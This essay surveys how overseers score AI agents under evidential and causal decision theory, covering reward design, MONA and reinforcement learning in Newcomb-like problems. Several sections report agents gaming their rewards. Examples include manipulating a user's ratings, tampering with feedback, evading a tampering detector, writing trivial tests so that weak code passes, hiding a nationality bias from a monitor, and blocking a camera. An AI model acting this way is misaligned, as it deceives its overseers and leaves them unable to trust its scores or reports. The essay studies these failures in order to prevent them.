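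The overseer's estimates also have to be consistent with each other. The designer can ask for her estimate of U before a report, her estimate after each possible report, and her probability for each report. If the probability-weighted average of the later estimates doesn't equal the first, she isn't following the law of total expectation, and the proofs don't apply to her scores. This test is particularly useful when the overseer is a language model, since such models often update incorrectly.

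### Private information that depends on the action

The overseer's private information Er is meant to be something like how much she values an extra dollar. In Oesterheld's causal graph, it affects only the score, and nothing affects it. The proofs for mixed pairs under action-based scoring rely on this to replace P(er | a) with P(er | do(a)) or to apply Rule 2.

Suppose instead that the overseer knows whether the opaque box is full, but the agent doesn't. She uses the causal formula. If the box is full, she gives a reward of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,001,000 for taking both. If it is empty, she gives 0 and 1,000. An agent that uses EDT treats its choice as evidence about what she knows, so it expects the usual 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. It therefore takes one box, although according to the table for action-based scoring it would take both.

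The opposite pair, a CDT agent with an overseer that uses the conditional formula, also changes its behaviour. The agent expects 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both despite the overseer's formula, so it takes both. Pairs in which the agent and overseer share a theory behave as before. Oesterheld's proof for the CDT pair under action-based scoring applies Rule 2, which fails here, but the law of total expectation gives the same result without it.

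This example still satisfies equations 7 and 8, which define action-based scoring, because once the overseer knows what is in the box and what the agent did, she learns nothing new from further observations. A designer who checks only those equations would miss the problem. Scoring early doesn't prevent it either, because the overseer may have learned what was in the box before the agent chose. She can safely use what the agent also knows, but her private information has to be independent of the action.

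Training could create the same dependence in a less contrived way. Suppose a manager's past ratings shaped a delivery car's habits, and she now oversees the car. She gives careful driving a score of 0.6. She gives speeding 1 if she values punctuality highly and 0 if she doesn't, and the car assigns each case a probability of 50%. Speeding has an expected score of 0.5, so the car should drive carefully. But if the car has no record of the old ratings, its choice to speed is evidence that she rewarded speeding. If this evidence makes it 80% likely that she values punctuality highly, the expected score of speeding under EDT is 0.8, and the car speeds.

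A designer can look for this by listing where each piece of the overseer's private information came from and asking whether the same source also influenced the agent or a predictor. If there are records of many decisions, the designer can also test whether the agent's action helps to predict that information after allowing for everything the agent knew, which would show that the two aren't independent.

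### Actions that change how the overseer scores

Every proof replaces R with the overseer's estimate of U. This assumes that she calculates the estimate correctly and that the agent receives it unchanged. An agent that can alter the score may do better by altering it. If the treatments score 0.8 and 0.6, and a third action harms the patient but adds 1 to whatever score the agent receives, the agent will take the third action under either decision theory and either kind of scoring.

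Oesterheld's related assumption that U depends only on the world is less important. Suppose the overseer adds a fixed bonus for driving within the speed limit. The bonus adds the same amount under the conditional and causal formulas, so the results still hold. She could also include the action in the history that U depends on. The problem arises when an action changes the score without changing U.

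Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant may learn to change her preferences so that she is easier to satisfy, or to make her more inclined to give high ratings. Uesato and colleagues wanted a training method that works even when the agent can influence every source of feedback.

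One solution they considered was to have a supervisor score a written description of each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action can't corrupt its own score. This resembles Oesterheld's advice to score before seeing anything new. The description might still manipulate the person who reads it, however. They thought it impractical to involve a person at every step.

Their alternative, decoupled approval, has the agent draw two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. The agent then learns only about the query. Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. Work deserves a score of 1, and tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step:

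| | Average score for work | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor scores the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Supervisor scores an independent query | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In the second row, tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so work keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if corruption adds the same number to the score whatever the query is, it doesn't change the average update to the agent under their version of a training method called policy gradients.

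The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
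| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But much of the improvement came from approval alone. The approval-trained agents maximised the approval of each step separately, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, though they often moved blocks they came across while collecting apples. The approval came from a program trained on the true rewards, which is a much better overseer than most designers will have.

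Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real cases. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score only when the query is about those same actions. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is admirable. If tampering in the example above adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering, work averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to tamper. The supervisor may also find it harder to score an action that the agent never carried out.

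Decoupling can also affect which decision theory results. Suppose the overseer sees the agent take one box, and the query is taking both. If she treats the action she saw as evidence that the opaque box is full, she scores the query at 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. She would have scored a query of taking one box at 900,000. Taking both always scores 1,000 more, as it does under CDT. An overseer who wants to use the conditional formula therefore has to ignore the action the agent took and score the query as if it were the agent's actual choice.

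More recent work has dealt mainly with multi-step plans. As Filan put it to Lindner, an agent that tampers usually puts effort into it early to collect high rewards later, and MONA gives the early step no credit for those later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA mitigates multi-step reward hacking "in favour of the easier-to-address single-step reward hacking." MONA therefore gives little protection in the single decisions that Oesterheld considers, where one action can both corrupt the score and collect it.

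To detect tampering, a designer can compare the score the agent received with a separate record of the score the overseer gave. This will miss cases in which the agent has changed the overseer's own judgement, so a second overseer who had no contact with the agent should rescore a sample of the actions. The designer should be careful about training the agent on the results of these checks, because it may learn to evade them. In the experiment, the agent that lost points for detected tampering learned to move the blocks a little at a time and avoided detection in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy the system, but an agent that has learned to evade the detector during training may pass that test too.

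### Two copies of one program

Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy gets a utility of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies receive the same input and always make the same choice. Someone who learns what the agent chooses can therefore infer that its utility is 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

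In an ordinary causal graph, the common source code influences both the agent's choice and its copy's, so the graph implies that the choices are independent for anyone who knows the code. But an overseer can know the code without having worked out what it will do, and then she can still infer the copy's choice from the agent's. If she relies on the graph and gives the copy an even chance of cooperating, she scores cooperation at 1 and defection at 2. Her agent defects, although the correct conditional expectation is higher for cooperation.

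Oesterheld excludes such cases because standard causal graphs can't represent them, and suggests two ways to include them. The first is to change the definition of causation so that this kind of dependence counts as causal. For example, we could add a variable for the output of the abstract algorithm, with arrows to both copies' choices. His proofs cover this change because the result is still an ordinary causal graph. But CDT's recommendation may depend on the new definition. CDT defects if an intervention sets only the agent's choice, because the copy's choice then stays the same, but cooperates if the intervention sets the algorithm's output, because both choices then change.

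*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses a comparable device, representing the agent's decision rule as a separate variable. A decision is then evidence about the rule, which in turn is evidence about what a predictor forecast.

The second repair keeps the usual definition of causation and adds a new kind of link for dependence without causation. This requires a new version of CDT, so the proofs don't directly apply. Oesterheld still expects the results to hold, because both theories would probably treat such a link like a causal arrow pointing towards the action.

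A designer should check whether U depends on what other copies of the agent do, and whether those copies will receive similar inputs. The designer should also check whether the overseer is a copy of the agent, as when a language model grades its own answers. The agent's choice may then be evidence about the overseer's private judgement, in which case Er is no longer independent of the action.

### Finite sets and a ready-made model

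Oesterheld assumes that actions, observations, private information and utilities each have finitely many possible values, so he can write every average as an ordinary sum. With infinitely many values, we need infinite sums or integrals, but the law of total expectation still holds if the expected values are finite.

Expected utilities aren't always finite. Suppose a gamble gives a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and an overseer can't give a higher score to the same gamble with an extra unit of utility added to every prize. A designer can avoid this by setting upper and lower limits on U. Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, can also cause a problem, because each exact angle may have zero probability and the conditional formula then needs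 a more general definition. Rounding the angles to a finite list avoids this.

Oesterheld also assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, which may be implicit, and knows how its overseer scores. The proofs show what the agent will choose given that model. If the agent wrongly believes that the overseer uses the causal formula, it will take both boxes even if she sees only the action and uses the conditional formula. The designer can check what the agent knows about the scoring by asking it to predict its score for each action and comparing the predictions with the scores the overseer would give. An agent that is still learning may fail this test at first.

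How much the agent has to learn depends on what its overseer scores. If she scores only the action, the agent in Newcomb's problem can learn the average score of each of the two actions without knowing that there is a predictor. If she scores the money, the agent's behaviour depends on how it estimates the effect of each choice, so we have to look beyond the proofs to how designers train real agents.

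### A checklist for the designer

The first five assumptions can break the result. The last three mainly simplify the proof.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows what the agent knows about U | Early scores can favour the wrong action | Does anything the agent can see predict errors in the scores? |
| They share one probability distribution | What the overseer sees affects whose beliefs govern | Do they give the same probabilities after seeing the same evidence? |
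| Er is independent of the action | The action-based results for mixed pairs can fail | Does the action help to predict Er? |
| The action doesn't alter the scoring | Neither theory may govern with respect to U | Do separate records and a second overseer confirm the scores? |
| All dependence comes from causation | Estimates taken from the causal graph can be wrong | Does U depend on other copies, and does the graph include their common algorithm? |
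| U depends only on the world | Nothing, if both formulas value the action equally | Can the history include the action? |
| The sets of values are finite | Usually nothing, if expected values are finite | Does U have upper and lower limits? |
| The agent already has a model | The result applies once it has learned an accurate one | Can the agent predict its score for each action? |

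## Scoring a sequence of decisions

So far, the agent has made one choice and received one score. A delivery car makes thousands of choices on a trip, and its overseer may care about the whole trip. Suppose she assigns a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility to every possible history, meaning the full list of what the agent observed and did. Can she divide this utility into rewards, one given after each step?

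Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that she can. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences can be described this way.

### Paying for each change in utility

One method works for any utility function. Let h be the history so far, t the next step (an observation and an action), and h·t the history with t added at the end. After each step, the overseer pays the change in utility:

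r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Here u(h) is the utility of a history that stops at h, and each step's score is the change in u. Suppose a delivery car leaves the depot (u = 0), dents a parked car (u = −0.4) and then delivers its parcel (u = 0.6). The dent scores −0.4 and the delivery scores 1, so the total is 0.6, the utility of the whole trip. The intermediate utilities always cancel, so an agent that maximises its expected total score also maximises the expected utility of the history.

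The drawback is that the overseer has to remember the whole history, because the score for a step can depend on anything before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that an overseer with limited memory may be unable to do this. Designers therefore usually prefer a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

### When the latest step is enough

An overseer who satisfies the four vNM axioms can already compare differences in utility. She prefers A to B by the same amount as C to D exactly when an even chance of A or D is as good to her as an even chance of B or C.

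Bowling and colleagues use this idea in a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be lotteries over histories, and let t·A be lottery A with step t placed before every history in it. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B

w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ~ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A,

where w = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

Placing t first multiplies the difference in utility between any two futures by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, an even chance of t·A or B is as good as an even chance of t·B or A. In each gamble, t comes before one of the two futures, and the overseer doesn't mind which one it delays.

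The Markov Reward Theorem states that her preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is now the history that follows t, and the empty history has a utility of 0. To derive this equation from the axioms, let A be the history h and B the empty history ε. The two lotteries in the fifth axiom have the same expected utility, so multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

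u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) is 0, we get the theorem's equation by setting r(t) = u(t).

For three steps, the utility is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is always 1, this is the sum of the rewards. If γ is a constant below 1, later rewards count for less, as in the discounting that many reinforcement learning systems use. A step with γ = 0 ends the episode, because nothing after it counts.

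Earlier work led up to this theorem. Pitis (2019) analysed the usual objectives of reinforcement learning in terms of rational preferences, and argued that a single fixed discount can't represent all of them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) then added only one axiom to the original four, memorylessness, which requires the overseer to rank two futures the same way whatever led up to them. The five axioms give the same equation, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1.

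Bowling and colleagues use the term "objective goals" for the case where the preferences belong to a separate designer. The theorem then applies to histories of her observations, not the agent's. She can send the agent r and γ separately, or she can discount the rewards herself and send one number per step. In the second case, the only thing she has to remember about the past is the product of all the γs so far.

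### Exactly one coffee

Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an overseer wants a robot to bring her exactly one coffee. No coffee has a utility of 0, one has a utility of 1, and two or more have a utility of 0. If c is the step of bringing a coffee, then r(c) = u(c) = 1, and the theorem requires

u(c·c) = 1 + γ(c) × 1 = 0.

So γ(c) would have to be −1. Her preference for a coffee over nothing reverses after the first coffee, and a γ between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it. Allowing γ = −1 wouldn't solve the problem, because three coffees would then have a utility of 1 − 0 = 1.

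If she sets γ(c) to 0, the robot has a reason to bring the first coffee but is indifferent to bringing a second. If she remembers the history, she can score the first coffee +1, the second −1 and any others 0, so that the total is 1 for one coffee and 0 for any other number.

She can also count the coffees and treat the count as part of what she observes, so that the first and second coffees are different steps with different rewards. Bowling and colleagues expect a variant of their axiom to cover such counters. The robot needs to know the count too, because otherwise the same action will seem to score +1 on some occasions and −1 on others.

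Other goals have no utility function over histories, so remembering the past doesn't help. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to maximise one expected total while keeping another above a limit. Suppose a fast trip scores 1 for punctuality and −1 for safety, a slow trip scores 0 for punctuality and 1 for safety, and the overseer wants the most punctual plan whose average safety score is at least 0. She prefers an even chance of fast or slow to always going fast, which breaks the limit.

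Now suppose that the car follows the chosen plan only if a coin lands heads, and goes slowly on tails. The first plan then makes the car go fast a quarter of the time, and the second makes it go fast half the time. Both stay within the limit, so she prefers the second. Mixing the same outcome into both plans has reversed her preference, which violates independence.

### Adding a constant to every step

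For a single choice, the overseer can add any constant to her scores without changing what the agent does. For a sequence of choices, under the theorem, she can only multiply the rewards by a positive number. Adding a positive constant to each step's reward would raise the total for an episode of n steps by n times that constant, so longer episodes would gain more.

Suppose a car scores 10 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes three steps and a detour takes six, so their totals are 7 and 4. If the overseer adds 2 to the score for every step to avoid negative scores, the totals become 13 and 16, and the car takes the detour.

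Subtracting a constant can have worse effects. Suppose the car can also end the episode on its first step by driving into a ditch, for a total of −1. If she subtracts 5 from the reward at every step, the direct route then totals −8 and the ditch totals −6, so the car drives into the ditch.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if every episode has the same number of steps, if the overseer adds it only once per episode, or if the agent runs forever with a fixed discount γ below 1. In each case, the constant changes every total by the same amount.

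### Choosing a policy or choosing each act

Oesterheld's results about whose decision theory governs the agent concern a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a policy, a rule that gives the agent an action for every situation it might meet. If the agent chooses a policy once and the scores for each step add up to the overseer's estimate of U, we can treat the total as a single score for the policy and apply the results.

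An agent that makes a new decision at each step may behave differently. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1997 with the example of an absent-minded driver. His road has two identical exits, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. Leaving at the first exit has a utility of 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

Suppose he chooses a policy before setting out, and p is the probability that he continues at an exit. His expected utility is

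4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about 1.33.

Now suppose he has adopted this policy and reconsiders it at an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he might think there is a 60% chance that this is the first. What he should do depends on how he thinks his present act is related to what he does at the other exit:

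- If he holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed, as CDT suggests, leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he has no reason to change his policy.
- If he takes his present choice as evidence that he does the same at the other exit, as EDT suggests, he maximises 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p). The best p is now 1/3.

In the second case, changing the policy also changes the probability that he is at the first exit. If he keeps recalculating, he settles at p = 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19, so he does worse by deciding at each exit than by choosing a policy in advance. This result assumes that, when he works out which exit he is at, he counts a drive twice if it takes him to both exits. Philosophers disagree about whether he should. A program with no memory that receives the same input at two points in a task faces the same problem.

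### EDT and CDT over several steps

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend both theories to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The agent has a fixed lifetime, and values an action a after history h by averaging over the next observation e:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × (u(e) + the value of continuing after e).

The theories differ in what goes after the bar:

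- Action-evidential decision theory uses P(e | h, a), so the agent treats only its next action as evidence.
- Policy-evidential decision theory uses P(e | h, a, π), where π is the rest of its policy. The agent also treats what it would do later as evidence.
- Sequential CDT uses P(e | h, do(a)).

CDT has only one version because intervening on a later action gives no information about what the agent will observe now. The two versions of EDT agree when only one decision remains.

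In one of their examples, a parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Someone who pets a kitten is therefore more likely to have the parasite, but petting doesn't cause the infection. In the longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for and remove the parasite, and may meet a kitten later.

An agent that uses policy-evidential theory notes at the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten. It takes this as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't see the doctor. An agent that uses action-evidential theory has no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. An agent that uses CDT sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

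They also consider two longer versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will make it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look into the opaque box before choosing.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With a contract before the forecast | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
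| With a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

The CDT agent pays for the contract because it makes the predictor forecast one-boxing. The EDT agents would take one box anyway, so they don't need it. They avoid looking inside the opaque box because they would take both boxes once they knew its contents, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this.

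Everitt and his co-authors judge a theory by how much utility its followers obtain. By this standard CDT does worse in the Newcomb problems and EDT does worse in the kitten problems, so they don't regard either as the final answer.

An overseer who scores each step by the conditional formula must also choose between the two versions of EDT. If she treats the agent's whole policy as evidence, she may give the agent a good score for skipping the doctor merely because it isn't the kind of agent that pets kittens. She won't do this if she treats only the latest action as evidence.

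An overseer who prefers CDT has less theory to guide them. *Subjective Causality* (2024) derives a person's beliefs about causes from her preferences between interventions, but covers only one-step decisions. It does predict that someone who reasons with causal models will be consistent over a sequence of simple interventions.

### Scoring each step by its expected later value

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by making each step a separate decision. This is the idea behind MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises its present reward plus its expected future rewards. In MONA, the agent maximises only

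r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. If her estimates were perfect, maximising one step at a time would produce the best possible plan.

Each step is now a single choice, so adding a constant to all the scores for a step is harmless again, and Oesterheld's results apply to each step separately. The approval part of the score can't depend on the action's observed consequences, so it is action-based, and the overseer's decision theory governs how the agent pursues long-term value. The immediate reward can still depend on an outcome, which gives the agent's own decision theory some influence.

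Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where an agent could cheat over several steps. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same scoring and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected what the agent learned about the first.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of the tests it passed.

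With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It scored highly, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The agent trained with MONA scored lower, but its code did better on those tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much, and they think this affected what it learned.

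In the second environment, the loan task, the applicant's nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. Agents trained with MONA scored about as well as they could without using nationality. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't distinguish between the two kinds of agent, since the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both.

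To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't change. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the ordinary agent's summary described her finances favourably, but when she was English it warned that she had very little money left over.

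The researchers accidentally ran one experiment that rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still hid the information in its wording. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the monitor's penalty had little effect.

The third environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The researchers meant the episode to end when the camera detected the first block going in, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view with a block and then push both blocks in. The fully myopic agent pushed in one block, as intended, while agents that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera.

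The researchers then added random errors to the overseer's estimates of future value. With larger errors, an agent that looked only one step ahead performed the task less reliably, but it performed well again when it could plan a few steps ahead. Even with large errors, some planning length let the agent do the task well without obstructing the camera, though a designer wouldn't necessarily know that length in advance.

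### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward, because it doesn't maximise the total. This was an advantage in the programming task, where the measured reward was misleading. When the reward is accurate, the agent may miss strategies like AlphaGo's baffling move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. They considered it most useful when designers can trust neither their measurements of outcomes nor their ability to judge the agent's individual steps.

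The size of this drawback also depends on how the overseer estimates future value. The safest method they describe is to approve an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This rules out plans that she could recognise as good but couldn't carry out. She can instead estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues, as they did when constructing approval in the two language-model tasks. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases.

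The overseer could get better estimates from a prediction market, but the traders might notice the applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable. If she instead lets the agent finish the task and scores the first step by the result, she has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. This may severely restrict a very capable agent, and they don't know how small the steps would have to be.

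## Finding out how a trained agent maximises its score

Oesterheld's results apply to an agent that already has beliefs about the world and uses EDT or CDT to maximise its expected score. Designers rarely write either theory into a system they train by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and changes its behaviour in response to the scores it receives. To predict what it will do in Newcomb's problem, we have to look at how it learns.

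### When the reward depends on the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners whose environment reacts to their policy as well as to their actions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car experiments by driving carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which it is doing. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so the experiment favours careful driving. But if many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut the cars off, and the cars' trips become much longer.

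In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the situation and the action. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomb-like decision process, it can also depend directly on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and taking both pays 15 or 5. The average rewards are:

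- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5

Under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which rises with p. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5.

Bell and colleagues considered value-based learners, which estimate the average reward for each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another to keep their estimates accurate. Suppose a learner takes one box 99% of the time. Taking one box earns 9.9 on average, but its occasional experiments with taking both earn 14.9, so it switches. The predictor then expects it to take both boxes 99% of the time. Taking both now earns 5.1 on average and taking one earns 0.1, so the learner doesn't switch back. Its average reward has fallen from 9.95 to 5.05.

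### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from the philosophical view that a decision is rational only if the chosen acts still look best after one has decided. In this Newcomb problem, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes the actions with the highest estimated values almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If any available action were better than one the policy uses, the estimates would reveal this and the learner would move away from the policy. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition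 if the rewards change smoothly with the policy, the learner adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and it tries every action infinitely many times, though it can explore less and less often.

If exploration stops, the learner may never find out what the other actions would earn. A weaker condition then applies, requiring only that the actions the policy does take have equal expected rewards. Always taking one box satisfies this because the policy includes only one action, so a learner could settle on one box if it stopped exploring early enough.

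Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find it. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the agent's policy, and the agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, Death also goes there with probability d, so the expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing. These are equal only if d is one half, so choosing by a fair coin toss is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

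A learner that takes its favourite action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time can't follow this policy. If it favours Damascus, it earns 0.1 there and 9.9 in Aleppo, so it comes to favour Aleppo. Death then goes to Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. Even if the learner spends half its time in each city in the long run, its average reward is only about 0.2, because Death knows which city it currently favours.

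A learner can do better if its action probabilities change gradually with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which the agent gets 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The learner reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if the randomness of its choices decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which this kind of learner almost never converges, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

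### Repeating what has worked

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, reached what may look like the opposite conclusion, that an agent ends up following EDT if it faces a series of similar problems and repeats whatever has been followed by high rewards. The average reward that has followed an action estimates E[R | a], so an agent that repeats the action with the highest average does what EDT recommends.

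The two results agree once we specify what the predictor forecasts. Suppose it forecasts the act itself and is right 90% of the time. With the same payoffs, taking one box earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and taking both earns 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. These averages don't depend on how often the agent takes one box, so a value-based learner also learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning can represent this version.

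| Predictor forecasts | Agent's current policy | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Learner moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act, with 90% accuracy | Any | 9 | 6 | One box |
| The policy | One box 99% of the time | 9.9 | 14.9 | Both boxes |
| The policy | One box 50% of the time | 5 | 10 | Both boxes |
| The policy | One box 1% of the time | 0.1 | 5.1 | Both boxes |

The difference comes from exploration. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, it usually foresees the agent's random experiments too, so one-boxing is correlated with full boxes in the agent's records. If it knows only the probability of each act, it can't foresee an experiment. The agent's choice in that experiment is then no further evidence about the contents, and the experiment works like the intervention do(a). The agent learns what each act causes under its current policy, but not what would happen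 if it changed the policy.

An agent could avoid this by keeping records for whole policies. If it always took one box for 1,000 rounds and then always took both for another 1,000, it would record averages of 10 and 5 and go back to one-boxing. According to Bell and colleagues, most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems assumed that the agent assigns values to whatever it chooses, such as a policy. Their own learners choose a policy but assign values to acts.

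Bell and colleagues think that predicting an AI's policy is more realistic than predicting its act, because a predictor can read the program's probabilities from its source code without knowing which act it will randomly choose. But a predictor that also knew the seed of the program's random number generator could predict the act.

They don't cover policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. These methods make an action more likely when it has earned more than the alternatives. At p = 0.5 in the policy version, two-boxing earns 10 and one-boxing earns 5, so an ordinary policy gradient makes two-boxing more likely, even though the average reward, 5 + 5p, would rise if one-boxing became more likely. In informal notes, faabian explains that the correct gradient has an extra term for how the environment changes with the policy, and suggests that policy gradients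 should find the best policy if the predictor knows the seed. In that case, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, so the ordinary update makes one-boxing more likely.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to compare whole policies by their worst-case expected value. In the paper's Newcomb problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment is evidence that comparing policies works when the agent already has the right model, but it did not test whether training would produce such an agent.

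### What language models say

Language models are trained on text that includes discussions of Newcomb's problem, so a model may favour one answer to it before anyone rewards it for a choice. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about decision theories. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

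More capable models tend to give answers that favour EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend, and Anthropic also found it when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In a later comparison, the correlation between skill at decision theory and rejection of CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but 0.55 among OpenAI's. The cause is unclear. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check of seven models from early 2026, found that all seven gave the one-box answer. It suggests that the models may be repeating a view common among people who write about decision theory online.

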